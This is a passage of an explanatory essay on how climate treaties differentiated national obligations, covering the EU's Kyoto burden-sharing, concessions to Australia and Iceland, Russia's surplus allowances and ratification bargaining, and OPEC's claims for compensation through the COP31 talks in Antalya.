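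Turkey had the opposite problem, because the convention listed it among the developed countries that had to limit emissions and pay for others. Its delegate told the Berlin conference that Turkey was a developing country and would sign only if it received special treatment. In 2001 the parties removed it from the list of paying countries and recognised its special circumstances, and it joined the convention in 2004. Turkey could offer its membership in return for reclassification. Nobody could put similar pressure on Singapore or Qatar, which were already members and had no reason to ask for a change.

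### How the European Union divided its 8 per cent

Governments in the European Union did adjust targets to national circumstances. At Berlin the EU had reserved its members' right to meet their commitments jointly, and the Kyoto Protocol allowed this. In June 1998 EU ministers divided the 8 per cent cut among the 15 member states. UNFCCC's *Agreement between the European Community and its Member States under Article 4* (2002) contains the resulting targets.

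| Limit for 2008–2012, against the base year | Member states |
|---|---|
| −28% | Luxembourg |
| −21% | Denmark, Germany |
| −13% | Austria |
| −12.5% | United Kingdom |
| −7.5% | Belgium |
| −6.5% | Italy |
| −6% | Netherlands |
| 0% | Finland, France |
| +4% | Sweden |
| +13% | Ireland |
| +15% | Spain |
| +25% | Greece |
| +27% | Portugal |

Before its EU presidency in 1997, the Dutch government commissioned researchers to do the preparatory work. Their method, the Triptych approach, split each economy into three parts. For electricity, it took account of the fuels a country used. For heavy industry that competed internationally, it allowed for production to grow and assumed that efficiency would improve. For everything else, such as homes, cars and shops, it assumed that emissions per head would converge across the EU. Ministers used the results as a starting point for bargaining.

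The agreement says that the targets reflect expected growth, energy mix and industrial structure, but EUR-Lex's *UN climate negotiations*, an official EU summary, says that they reflect each country's relative wealth. Wealth explains why Portugal, Greece, Spain and Ireland could increase their emissions, but not why Sweden could too or why France did not have to cut. Both were rich, but they already produced most of their electricity from nuclear and hydroelectric plants and had few cheap cuts left. In UK Parliament's *Kyoto targets*, the British government also mentioned the scope for further reductions as a reason for the division.

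Some of the deep cuts were cheaper than they look. Luxembourg was replacing its blast furnaces with electric ones, which emit far less at the plant itself. Heavy industry in eastern Germany had collapsed after reunification, and British power companies were switching from coal to gas for commercial reasons. The German and British cuts alone slightly exceeded the EU's entire 8 per cent cut, so the other 13 members together could emit a little more than in the base year.

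The generous targets were also harder to meet than they look. The deal allowed Portugal to emit 127 per cent of its base-year level, 38 per cent more than the 92 per cent it would have been allowed under a uniform cut. Dessai and Michaelowa argue in *Burden Sharing and Cohesion Countries in European Climate Policy* that this target was a real constraint despite resembling free riding, because Portugal's economy was booming and its emissions were on course to grow much faster than the target allowed. The EU had underestimated how fast its poorer members would grow.

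The EU and its members met their commitments for 2008–2012, some by buying emission rights abroad. Their unequal deal lasted partly because the national targets were binding in EU law and the members were jointly responsible for the total. A government that broke the deal would have faced the EU's courts and still had to deal with the same partners in every other negotiation. Other groups of states rarely have either of these safeguards.

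### The Australian and Icelandic concessions

Australia argued that a uniform target would cost it far more per head than it would cost Europe. Australia burned coal for most of its electricity, exported coal and energy-intensive goods such as aluminium, and had a fast-growing population. At Kyoto it obtained a target of 8 per cent above its 1990 emissions, while most other rich states accepted cuts.

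In the last hours of the conference, Australia also had a sentence added to Article 3.7 of the protocol. If changes in land use and forestry added more greenhouse gases than they removed in a state in 1990, that state must include its 1990 emissions from land-use change in the base used to calculate its target. In Australia, these emissions came mainly from clearing forest and bush for farming. Clearing accounted for nearly a quarter of the enlarged base and had already fallen steeply by 1997.

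In an example with round numbers close to Australia's, a state emits 100 units in 1990, 75 from energy, industry and farming and 25 from land clearing. Its target of 108 per cent allows it 108 units. If clearing has since fallen to 10 units, its other sources can emit 98, which is 31 per cent more than in 1990. Without the clause, the base would be 75 and the allowance 81. Another article of the protocol would still count clearing during 2008–2012 against the state, leaving 71 units for the other sources, 5 per cent less than in 1990. Australia could fairly argue that it was inconsistent to count clearing in the later years and leave it out of the base year. But the clause also gave Australia credit for a decline that had happened before the treaty existed.

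Iceland had fewer than 300,000 people, so one new aluminium smelter could raise its national emissions by a large percentage. It also had few emissions left to cut cheaply, because it already got almost all its electricity and most of its heating from rivers and hot springs. Kyoto gave it a target of 10 per cent above 1990, the highest of any state, but its government said this was not enough. In 2001, at Marrakesh, the parties agreed that a very small emitter could leave the carbon dioxide from a large new plant's industrial process out of its national total, if the plant ran on renewable energy and used the best available practices. The exception covered at most 1.6 million tonnes a year, nearly half of everything Iceland had emitted in 1990. Iceland joined the protocol the following year.

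### From two lists to "different national circumstances"

At Copenhagen in 2009, large developing countries for the first time wrote down what they would do about their own emissions. The Copenhagen Accord, which the conference noted but did not adopt, still had separate appendices for Annex I states, which entered economy-wide emission targets, and developing countries, which entered "actions". China and India promised to reduce emissions per unit of economic output, which allowed their total emissions to rise.

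Two years later in Durban, governments decided to negotiate a new agreement "applicable to all Parties". The decision did not mention differentiated responsibilities, and American and European negotiators took this to mean that the old division was over. India and China disagreed. Third World Resurgence, a magazine that covers the climate talks from a developing-country point of view, reported that in Warsaw in 2013 India objected to a draft because it referred to all parties and to commitments in the same sentence. Ministers from Brazil, South Africa and China shared the objection. The conference replaced "commitments" with "contributions", the word still used in the formal name for self-set targets.

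The Paris Agreement keeps the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities but adds the words "in the light of different national circumstances", which came from a joint statement by the United States and China in November 2014. The wording allowed China to say that the principle was intact and the United States to say that a country's responsibilities could change as it grew richer. The agreement refers to "developed" and "developing" countries but does not define either group or mention Annex I.

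### Finance after Belém and Antalya

The division is still clearest in the rules about money. The Paris Agreement requires developed countries to provide finance to developing ones (Article 9.1) but only encourages other countries to contribute. Developed countries had promised at Copenhagen to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, but did not reach that level until 2022. The parties set a new goal at Baku in 2024 of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. India and other developing countries called this far too low.

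At COP30 in Belém in November 2025, governments called for efforts to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035. This money pays for preparation for floods, droughts and other effects of climate change. They also set up a two-year work programme on finance. A year later, the Antalya conference left both the tripling and the work programme largely unsettled. According to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026), governments could not agree on a baseline for the tripling or a path towards it. They pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, which aims to raise at least $1.2 billion between 2026 and 2029. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation also remained undecided.

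Developing countries did obtain rules for the finance programme, which will run through 2027 and 2028. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, the programme will cover developed countries' duty to pay. Developing countries had wanted that duty at its centre. In an assessment published by Down To Earth, the Indian think tank Centre for Science and Environment called the outcome largely procedural. The United States, which would owe a large part of any such money, did not attend. The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026), an article from the newspaper's automated newsroom, reports that this was the country's second absence in a row.

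The conference's main political text, the "Antalya pact", failed because the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it for its weak wording on fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, give the view of Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries. They say many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact although it offered them little on finance. These countries also resented the EU's border charge on the carbon in certain imports, which makes exporters bear part of the cost of emissions even if their governments have not agreed to limit those emissions. After Antalya, every party to the Paris Agreement still has to set itself a target and only developed countries have a duty to pay, but the parties have not settled how much each developed country owes.

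### Fairness or the price of participation

Differentiation can be a matter of fairness, with states owing more if they have polluted more and can afford more. It can also be a concession that some states demand in return for joining. In the joining condition, an exemption brings c, the cost of membership, close to zero, so even a small payment is enough to attract a state. But an exempt state also adds almost nothing to K, the extra cuts that its membership brings about.

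People involved in the talks made both arguments. Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who had chaired the preparatory negotiations, told the Berlin conference that notably fewer countries would have ratified a strict treaty in 1992. Morrissey cites State Department officials who saw differentiation as a way to bring developing countries into the system of counting and reporting emissions, while Speth spoke of obligation.

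Fairness explains the original list well. Mali and Nepal had no power to block a treaty, yet they received the same exemption as China. In 1995 China and India also had a strong claim on all three grounds. A history of the treaties on the website E-International Relations describes Kyoto as putting effectiveness ahead of consensus, which is true for the states with targets, but the negotiators chose consensus for everyone else.

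Fairness does not explain why the list stayed fixed. A rule based on past emissions, emissions per head or income would have had a threshold at which a country lost its exemption. The Montreal Protocol had such a threshold for its ten-year delay, at 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-destroying chemicals per head each year. Germany's proposal could have led to something similar for the climate. It failed because developing countries, including those most likely to lose by it, rejected it, and a treaty without them would have been worth much less.

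The concession to Australia is even harder to call fair. Australia was rich and had some of the highest emissions per head in the world, so all the arguments made in Berlin supported a deep cut. The other governments gave it an easier target because it said its costs were high and they wanted it in the treaty. Australia then refused to ratify until December 2007, after a change of government. Its negotiators had secured the easier target when they agreed to the text, and nothing obliged Australia to ratify afterwards.

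The two readings also imply different things about finance. If the money is a debt for past emissions, developed countries owe it whatever the recipients do, but if it is a side payment, they can ask for something in return and stop paying when they no longer want the deal. Developing countries argue that it is a debt when they invoke Article 9.1. The pact proposed in Antalya combined more adaptation finance with provisions on electrification and carbon capture, which is closer to a side payment. No court can make a developed country pay, so in practice the money depends on whether its government still thinks the agreement is worth paying for.

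## Russia's ratification and its surplus allowances

Australia obtained an easy target at Kyoto partly because its emissions were growing, but Russia obtained one even though its emissions had already fallen steeply. The protocol let Russia emit as much in an average year from 2008 to 2012 as it had in 1990, shortly before the Soviet Union broke up and much of its heavy industry collapsed. By 1996, greenhouse gas emissions in the former communist states were 20 to 46 per cent below their base-year levels, according to *The Economic and Environmental Implications of the US Repudiation* (Löschel and Zhang, 2002). Russia therefore did not need to cut emissions when it accepted its target in 1997, and most forecasts indicated that it would not need to by 2012 either.

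### The size of the surplus

Under Kyoto, each state with a target received one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it was allowed to emit. The market analysis firm Point Carbon (2012) uses their official name, assigned amount units.

*The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 2001) estimated how many allowances Russia would have left. It counted only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, measured in tons of carbon (one ton of carbon corresponds to about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide). Russia's target was its 1990 level of 650 million tons a year, which gave it 3,250 million tons for the five-year commitment period. In the middle scenario it would emit about 2,373 million tons, leaving a surplus of 877 million tons, or 27 per cent of its allocation.

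The other five scenarios produced smaller surpluses. The smallest was 9 million tons, in a scenario where economies grew fast and burned a lot of coal. At prices between $20 and $150 a ton, the surplus in the middle scenario would have been worth roughly $20 billion to $130 billion over the five years. For comparison, Russia earned about $10 billion from natural gas exports in 1997.

Forests made these figures less certain. Studies disagreed on whether Russian forests absorbed more carbon than they released, and the gap between the highest and lowest estimates over five years was about 1,000 million tons, more than the whole surplus. Victor and colleagues left forests out and suggested that governments trade only emissions they could measure reliably.

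The actual surplus was larger than in the middle scenario. According to Russia's official inventories, its emissions of all greenhouse gases in 2008–2012 were about a third below the 1990 level. That left a surplus of more than 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent out of an allocation of 16.6 billion. The middle scenario corresponds to a surplus of about 3.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or roughly 4 billion if the other gases fell in proportion. Carbon Market Watch (2012), an advocacy group, cited a projected surplus of 13.2 billion tonnes for Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and central Europe together, almost three years of the European Union's emissions at the time.

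### Why Kyoto could not start without Russia

Of the 1990 emissions that counted towards Kyoto's 55 per cent threshold, the United States had 36.1 per cent and Russia 17.4 per cent. If the United States had ratified, the treaty could have met the threshold without Russia, since the other states had 82.6 per cent between them. Once the United States refused, the remaining states had 63.9 per cent with Russia and only 46.5 per cent without it.

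The treaty could not take effect if remaining states with more than 8.9 per cent between them refused to ratify. Only Russia could block it alone. Japan, with 8.5 per cent, would have needed Canada or Australia to join it. By January 2004, states with 44 per cent had ratified, according to Bellona (2004), a Norwegian environmental group, though it mistook these percentages for shares of world emissions. Australia would have added only about 2 points, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia.

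Russia had used this position at the conferences in Bonn and Marrakech in 2001, where governments settled the protocol's detailed rules. The Bonn agreement allowed it to claim credits for 17.63 million tons of carbon absorbed by managed forests each year. Almost all the other parties considered that agreement closed, but at Marrakech Russia demanded more and got 33 million tons a year. The increase added 77 million tons over five years to an allocation that already exceeded Russia's needs.

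The European Union also gave up its demand that states make at least half of their cuts at home, which would have limited how many Russian allowances they could buy. In *The Dismantling of a Breakthrough*, Böhringer and Vogt attribute these concessions to the veto that Russia and a group of Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gained when the United States left. In *The Evolution of a Climate Regime*, Babiker, Jacoby and colleagues list the easier targets for Russia, Japan and Canada among the main elements of the 2001 deal.

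### The loss of the largest buyer

The American exit made Russia indispensable, but it also removed the largest buyer of Russian allowances. In Löschel and Zhang's model, if the United States stays in the treaty, the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe sell 482 million tons of allowances in 2010 at $41 a ton of carbon, and the United States buys 306 million tons, almost two-thirds of the total.

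Without the United States, the other buyers need only 298 million tons, while the sellers have a surplus of 352 million that costs them nothing to supply. If the sellers compete freely, the price falls to zero. They can avoid this by forming a cartel and withholding most of the surplus. In the same model, a cartel sells 126 million tons at $66 a ton and earns $8.3 billion in 2010, compared with almost $20 billion in sales if the United States had stayed.

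Blanchard, Criqui and Kitous (2002), in *After The Hague, Bonn and Marrakech*, were less optimistic about what the sellers could recover. They calculated that even if the sellers offered only a tenth of their surplus, which was their best option, their gains would fall from more than $17 billion a year to about $1.6 billion at most. They expected less demand from the remaining buyers, who could also turn to offset credits from developing countries if Russia charged too much.

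| Model | Price with the United States, per ton of carbon | Without it | Without it, if sellers restrict supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Löschel and Zhang | $41 | $0 | $66 |
| Blanchard and colleagues | $48 ($28 with forest credits) | $0 | $17 |
| Böhringer and Löschel (2001), in *Market Power in International Emission Trading* | Baseline | −100% | −37% |
| Buchner, Carraro and Cersosimo (2002), in *Economic consequences of the US withdrawal from the Kyoto/Bonn Protocol* | Baseline | −35% | Not given |

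The percentages in the last two rows come from *Back to Kyoto?* (Buchner, Carraro and colleagues, 2002), which compares published models. In those models, the American exit alone lowers the allowance price by between 35 and 89 per cent, and the models that also count forest credits show larger falls. The 35 per cent estimate is the lowest because it accounts for the effect of the price on investment in technology. When allowances are cheap, firms invest less in saving energy, so emissions rise and states need more allowances, which limits the fall in price.

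These models could not predict how governments would trade. *The Kyoto-Marrakech System* objected that a competitive market was a poor guide, because allowances are worth something only if the governments holding them are willing to issue and sell them. Even so, a Russian official reading the forecasts in 2002 would have had little reason to count on the tens of billions of dollars that seemed possible before the United States withdrew.

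### The bargaining of 2002 to 2004

The Russian government sent conflicting signals about ratification for more than two years. In September 2002, Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov told the UN development summit in Johannesburg that Russia would ratify soon. Kotov (2002) considered the protocol promising for Russia but noted that ratification had recently run into problems. A year later, at a climate conference in Moscow, President Vladimir Putin said that the government had not yet decided whether to ratify, and joked that Russians would spend less on fur coats if the country were warmer.

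Andrei Illarionov, Putin's economic adviser, led the opposition. He disputed the science and compared the protocol to Soviet central planning and to Auschwitz. His main economic argument was that doubling Russia's GDP in ten years, as Putin wanted, would push emissions above the 1990 level, at which point the treaty would hold the economy back. In May 2004, experts at the Russian Academy of Sciences also advised against ratification.

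Illarionov's forecast was weak even on the evidence available at the time. Russia stayed below its ceiling in 2008–2012 in all three of the high-growth scenarios by Victor and colleagues, though only just in the coal-heavy one. The Russian economy actually grew by about 7 per cent a year until the financial crisis of 2008, while its emissions grew by only about 1 per cent a year. Services and oil revenue accounted for much of the growth, and firms replaced wasteful Soviet equipment.

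Russia had reason to worry about its fuel exports. In Böhringer and Vogt's model, if every state including the United States met its original Kyoto target without trading, lower demand for fossil fuels would reduce consumption in the former Soviet Union by 0.9 per cent. Trading and forest credits would turn that loss into a gain of 2.8 per cent, but only if the United States stayed in the treaty. Joining therefore had a small cost for Russia, and after the United States withdrew in 2001, Russia could no longer be sure that allowance sales would cover it.

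The European Union (EU) could also offer to support Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Russia had been trying to join since 1993 and needed agreement from its main trading partners. The EU had demanded that Russia raise its low domestic gas prices, which European officials regarded as a subsidy to Russian industry. On 21 May 2004, the two sides signed a deal in which Russia agreed to raise gas prices gradually and the EU supported its entry. Putin said afterwards that the EU had met Russia halfway on the WTO, that this could only help Kyoto, and that Russia would move faster towards ratification.

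The Russian cabinet approved ratification on 30 September 2004. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, voted for it by 334 to 73 on 22 October, and Putin signed the law in early November. Russia delivered its ratification to the United Nations on 18 November, and the protocol took effect 90 days later, on 16 February 2005.

### Whether allowances bought ratification

Other governments may have secured Russia's ratification by giving it surplus allowances. Russia could sell the allowances only if it ratified the Kyoto Protocol and the protocol took effect, so they were a reward for joining. Its demand for extra forest credits at Marrakech also shows that its negotiators cared about the size of the allocation.

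The timing does not fit this explanation well. Russia had secured both its target and the additional credits by November 2001 but did not ratify for three more years. If it was waiting for a good price, the delay did not help, because sales prospects worsened and the likely price fell. In 2003, Russian officials pressed possible buyers to guarantee purchases or investment and received no firm commitment. That October, the EU adopted an emissions trading scheme that did not let its firms use Russia's surplus allowances to comply.

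The trade explanation fits the timing much better. Putin himself linked Kyoto to the WTO talks in May 2004, and the cabinet acted four months later. But the EU had its own reasons to want Russia in the WTO, and it obtained higher gas prices and lower tariffs in return for its support. Outsiders cannot know how much more the EU would have demanded without Kyoto. Russia also gained the consent of only one partner, the EU. It did not reach agreement with the United States until 2006 or join the WTO until August 2012.

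In *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (2007), the political scientists Laura Henry and Lisa McIntosh Sundstrom argue that Putin wanted both trade concessions from the EU and the prestige of looking like a responsible member of the group of advanced industrial states. Prestige helps to explain why he overruled his own adviser and the Academy's experts. In late 2004 Western governments were criticising him over the prosecution of the oil company Yukos and his plan to appoint regional governors. Ratification let him do something that most of them wanted and the United States had refused to do. But Russia could have earned the same goodwill in 2002, so prestige alone does not explain the delay.

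Korppoo, Karas and Grubb (2006), in a Chatham House book also called *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, focus more on the economic opportunities that ratification opened and the administrative obstacles to using them. Some Russian companies wanted those opportunities, above all the electricity monopoly RAO UES, which hoped for foreign money to modernise its power stations.

Russia most plausibly ratified because its surplus kept the cost of ratifying low and the trade deal made it worthwhile. In the joining condition, the generous target kept c, Russia's cost, close to zero, and the EU's support for Russia's WTO entry supplied s, the side payment. K, the extra cuts that depended on Russia's membership, was unusually large because the treaty would have lapsed without Russia. But judging by his joke about fur coats, Russia's president probably put a low value on those cuts, so other governments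 had to offer him something else.

### Few sales and small effects on emissions

Russia earned very little from the surplus itself. It appears to have sold almost none of its allowances directly to other governments, while Ukraine and the Czech Republic sold some to Japan in 2009. Russia was slow to set up the rules and institutions for selling, and potential buyers wanted proof that it would spend the money on real emissions cuts. The recession of 2008–2009 then reduced demand. Russian companies earned some money from credits for individual projects, many of doubtful quality, but far less than the early forecasts.

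This also limited the damage to the climate. A surplus allowance raises emissions only when another state buys it and uses it instead of making a cut. Böhringer and Vogt calculated that the original targets, with all cuts made at home and the United States taking part, would have reduced world emissions in 2010 by 9.6 per cent compared with business as usual. Forest credits and free trading lowered the reduction to 4.4 per cent, and the American exit brought it close to zero.

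Löschel and Zhang obtained the same result for freely traded allowances after the American exit, but found that a sellers' cartel would keep 172 million tons of carbon a year off the market and force buyers to make those cuts themselves. Russia did not run such a cartel, but it sold so few allowances that the effect was similar. The remaining buyers had to rely on their own cuts, offset credits or smaller sellers. Russia's ratification brought binding limits into force for other states, although Russia did not have to cut its own emissions to meet its target.

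### The fight over carrying allowances forward

The unsold allowances became a problem when governments negotiated a second Kyoto period, from 2013 to 2020. Under the protocol's original rules, a state could carry all its unused allowances into the next period, but it could carry over project credits only up to 2.5 per cent of its allocation for each of the two types. States with a surplus could therefore have used allowances left over from the 1990s collapse to meet new targets or help others meet theirs. Bellona reported that talks at the Doha conference in late 2012 stalled over this question at the start of the second week. Russia, Ukraine and Poland had the largest interests in keeping the surplus, and many developing countries wanted to cancel it.

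Governments compromised by preserving the allowances but making them hard to use. A state with a target for the second period could put its old surplus in a reserve and draw on it if its emissions exceeded the new target. Other states could buy from these reserves only up to 2 per cent of their own first-period allocation, and the EU, Japan, Australia, Norway and Switzerland, among others, declared that they would not buy any. Russia had refused a second-period target, so it could neither use its surplus nor sell it.

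Another new rule was meant to prevent a fresh surplus. If a state's target allowed it to emit more per year than it had emitted on average in 2008–2010, the rule cancelled the difference. Ukraine had offered to keep its emissions at 76 per cent of their 1990 level, but they were already below half that level, so the rule removed a large part of the allowances it expected. The conference president declared the package adopted while Russia was trying to object. In June 2013 Russia, Ukraine and Belarus retaliated by blocking the agenda of one of the convention's permanent committees throughout a two-week session in Bonn.

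Victor and colleagues foresaw part of this in 2001. They expected Russia to sell its surplus quickly, because governments would renegotiate the targets every few years and take away any surplus still unsold. Russia did not sell, and the other governments did take the surplus away. Victor and colleagues also predicted that Russia would leave once the surplus ran out and the revenue stopped, but Russia turned down a second target while it still held billions of unused allowances, for which it had never found many buyers.

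## Oil exporters' claims for compensation

Russia had several worries about Kyoto, including lower fuel exports. For most members of the Organisation of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which coordinates its members' oil output, lower exports were the main problem with the treaty. No OPEC member had a target under Kyoto, but if Europe, Japan and the United States burned less oil, OPEC members would sell less or get a lower price, whether or not they joined the treaty.

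Some OPEC members had far more to lose than others. Petroleum exports were worth 27 per cent of OPEC's combined GDP in 2003, according to *An Analysis of the Role of OPEC as a G77 Member* (Dessai, 2004), a report for the environmental group WWF. The share was 59 per cent in Libya and 40 per cent in Saudi Arabia, but less than 5 per cent in Indonesia, which was then a member.

In the joining condition, b is the value a state places on each cut. For a state like Saudi Arabia, b is negative if the income it loses outweighs what it gains from a more stable climate. The state bears this loss whether or not it joins the treaty. A state that sells AI chips could face the same problem if its customers agreed to an AI pause. An oil exporter can still gain by joining, because a member can ask for a side payment and use its place in the talks to weaken the treaty. If its membership leads to fewer cuts,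 K is also negative, so b × K is a gain. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the Kyoto Protocol only in January 2005, after Russia's ratification had ensured that it would take effect.

### What the treaties promise

Dessai reports that OPEC members would support the 1992 convention only if it included Article 4.8. That article is the first of several provisions on "response measures", which are climate policies that may harm other economies.

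| Provision | What it promises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Convention, Article 4.8 | All parties give "full consideration" to the actions developing countries need because of climate change or response measures, including funding, insurance and technology | A duty to take those actions, an amount and a payer |
| Convention, Article 4.9 | Parties take full account of the least developed countries' needs when they provide funding and technology | Any mention of oil exporters |
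| Convention, Article 4.10 | Parties take into consideration economies that response measures could harm, notably those that depend on fossil fuels | Any mention of money |
| Kyoto, Article 2.3 | Annex I states "strive" to choose policies that minimise harm to others, including effects on international trade | A limit on how much harm is acceptable |
| Kyoto, Article 3.14 | Annex I states strive to meet their targets in ways that minimise harm to developing countries, and the parties consider funding, insurance and technology | A duty to set up a fund |

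Article 4.8 lists countries that climate change harms, such as small islands and countries prone to drought, alongside countries that climate policy harms because they depend on fossil fuel income. This later allowed exporters to insist that the parties deal with both together.

Before Kyoto, OPEC members proposed a compensation fund for developing countries that lost income through Annex I states' policies. The other developing countries included it in their common position to secure OPEC's support, though few were enthusiastic. The Annex I states rejected it. OPEC then argued for packaging the fund with the clean development mechanism, the scheme for offset credits from developing countries. This also failed, and exporters got Articles 2.3 and 3.14 instead of a fund.

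In 1998 the legal scholar Farhana Yamin thought Article 2.3 could become the most heavily litigated part of the Kyoto Protocol because it refers to trade. Saudi Arabia criticised rich countries' energy taxes in WTO committees in 2002, but it could not bring a formal case because it was not yet a WTO member. At Marrakesh in 2001, exporters won a rule requiring developed states to report every year on how they try to limit the harm. OPEC wanted the enforcement branch of Kyoto's compliance committee to examine these reports, but developed countries insisted on the facilitative branch, which gives advice.

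### Forecasts of lost revenue

In October 1999 Shokri Ghanem, head of research at the OPEC secretariat, predicted that OPEC would lose $23 billion a year in export revenue if developed countries used carbon taxes to meet their Kyoto targets. Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ Newsletter* (1999) reports that he expected developed countries' oil demand to fall by 6.5 million barrels a day by 2010. An appendix to Dessai's report discusses a figure nearly three times as high, $63 billion a year.

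In its 2001 report, the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research, compared the published forecasts. In the most pessimistic one, if states with targets cannot trade emission rights, OPEC's revenue in 2010 is 25 per cent lower than it would be without Kyoto. The oil price is 17 per cent lower, which implies that OPEC also sells about 10 per cent less oil. With trading, the price is only a little over 7 per cent lower. Every study still showed OPEC's production and revenue growing until at least 2020.

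*Will OPEC lose from the Kyoto Protocol?* (Barnett, Dessai and Webber, 2004) argued that the models exaggerated the losses. It identified more than a dozen assumptions that accounted for the differences between forecasts. OPEC's own model started from high oil demand, so meeting a fixed target required a larger cut. The model also assumed that states would meet their targets by reducing carbon dioxide alone, although the protocol covered six gases. Most of the studies left out the American withdrawal and the Marrakesh rules on forests and trading, both of which would have lowered the estimated losses.

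Barnett and colleagues also argued that OPEC could restrict supply and perhaps make up the whole loss through higher prices. This part of their critique is less convincing, because members would have to agree on who pumps less, and those that cut most might still lose. Barnett and colleagues themselves expected the losses to be unequal.

OPEC's complaint had some basis in economic theory. A group of importers that limits its demand can push down the oil price, much as a cartel of sellers can push it up. *A Strategic Trade and Environmental Policy Argument for the Kyoto Protocol* (Yu, 2001) showed in a model that the treaty could transfer some of OPEC's oil profits to the treaty's members, even if they cared nothing about the environment. Importers would then gain part of what exporters lost, and could in principle pay it back.

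The amount of compensation would be almost impossible to establish. Anyone calculating it would need to separate Kyoto's effects on the oil market from those of new technology, economic growth and unrelated taxes. The average price of oil rose from less than $20 a barrel in 1999 to about $80 in 2010, largely because of demand from China and other countries without emissions targets, and that increase obscured any loss from the treaty.

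Barnett and colleagues suggested ways to reduce the harm without compensation. Developed countries could end coal subsidies, tax fuels according to their carbon content, produce less oil and gas themselves and help exporters develop other industries. The first two would shift demand from coal to oil and gas, which emit less carbon for the same energy. OPEC had long called for an end to coal subsidies, though it also wanted lower taxes on oil, which would encourage people to burn more.

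### Negotiating tactics

Saudi Arabia was the most active exporter in the talks. *Striving for No* (Depledge 2008) uses its record as a case study of a government that takes part in negotiations in order to obstruct them. Dessai interviewed ten people in 2004, most of them delegates from developing countries, including two from an OPEC state. WWF commissioned Dessai's report and the interviewees were anonymous, so the complaints about individual meetings are hard to check. The disputes over voting rules and adaptation funding are easier to verify because official decisions reflect them.

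One tactic OPEC countries used before the 1995 Berlin conference was to demand that the parties adopt any protocol by consensus and give OPEC a seat on the conference's steering committee. The dispute kept the parties from agreeing on their rules of procedure. They still have no general rule for deciding matters of substance by vote, so a small group can hold up most decisions. The majority can sometimes get around such a group, as it did in 1996 when it formally recognized a ministerial declaration and let the opponents record their objections.

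Exporters also demanded "equal progress" on all issues. Poor and low-lying countries wanted money to adapt to climate change, and exporters would not let talks on this advance unless talks on response measures advanced too. At Marrakesh, the parties set up a separate fund for the least developed countries, but in 2003 and 2004 the dispute over response measures still blocked progress on the wider decision about adaptation, insurance and technology. Barnett (2008), in *The Worst of Friends*, argued that unity with OPEC harmed most developing countries by delaying adaptation aid and prolonging their dependence on expensive oil imports.

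Delegates told Dessai that Saudi negotiators also used cruder methods. They said the Saudis proposed text that made no sense or that other states could never accept, sometimes spoke for all developing countries without a mandate, and at other times stayed away from meetings, which left the developing countries without a common position. One OPEC delegate replied that exporters had little chance to explain themselves and that others wrongly thought they were "filthy rich".

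The pattern continued after Kyoto. CSSN's *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (2023), an issue paper from a network of social scientists, found that Saudi envoys were among the most active in all parts of the climate talks. They often resisted efforts to curb fossil fuels, disputed new climate science and promoted carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide so that countries can keep burning oil and gas.

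### Forums instead of a fund

The main financial concession came in the 2001 Marrakesh deal, when the parties created the Special Climate Change Fund and included economic diversification in oil-exporting countries among its purposes. Two years later the EU refused to pay for diversification, saying that some members' laws did not allow it. The other developing countries supported OPEC because they thought the EU was going back on the deal. The parties gave priority to adaptation and technology and postponed the decision on diversification.

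After that, exporters mostly got places to discuss the problem. The parties set up a forum on response measures in 2011 and the Katowice Committee of Experts in 2018. The committee's 14 members study how climate policies affect other economies, including how countries can diversify and help workers in declining industries, but they cannot order anyone to pay. The Paris Agreement only asks states to consider the concerns of the countries whose economies are most affected.

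As of December 2026, there is still no fund to compensate countries for lost oil income. The finance programme agreed at Antalya created no separate fund, according to the Lebanese news site Libnanews. Countries harmed by climate change itself have the Loss and Damage Fund, which governments agreed to create in 2022. It has received 176 requests from 119 developing countries for about $2.8 billion, Hürriyet Daily News reports.

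### The European carbon border levy

The EU's levy on the carbon in imports has applied in full since 1 January 2026 to products including steel, aluminium, cement and fertilisers, according to Infobae's *La COP31 deja pendientes definiciones clave para el comercio internacional* (2026). The EU wants to keep factories from moving to countries without a carbon price, which also worried American senators in 1997. It deducts from the levy any carbon price that a producer has already paid at home.

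The levy does not cover crude oil, but several oil exporters also sell aluminium or fertilisers. Exporters that had asked rich countries for compensation now faced a charge on their other industries because of a rich country's climate policy. They could cite Kyoto's reference to effects on trade and the convention's clause against disguised trade restrictions. In May 2025 Russia opened a WTO dispute over the levy.

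Oil exporters have more allies on this issue than they had on lost oil revenue. *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of another weak summit* (Dinakar, 2025) reports that India calls the levy a non-tariff barrier and that COP30 left the dispute unsettled. At COP31, the first draft of the main political text called on developed countries to end unilateral climate trade measures by the end of 2027. The parties never adopted that text, so the conference took no decision on the levy.

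Accounts of the final bargaining differ. Business Standard's *Energy security trumps climate action at COP31* (2026) reports that Russia and a group including Saudi Arabia, India and China refused any mention of fossil fuels. Sources in the Turkish presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference based on earlier decisions, but the EU then objected to the trade provisions. The EU publicly blamed the fossil fuel wording instead. The presidency had an interest in showing that its compromise had nearly worked, so its account warrants some caution.

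### The shipping vote

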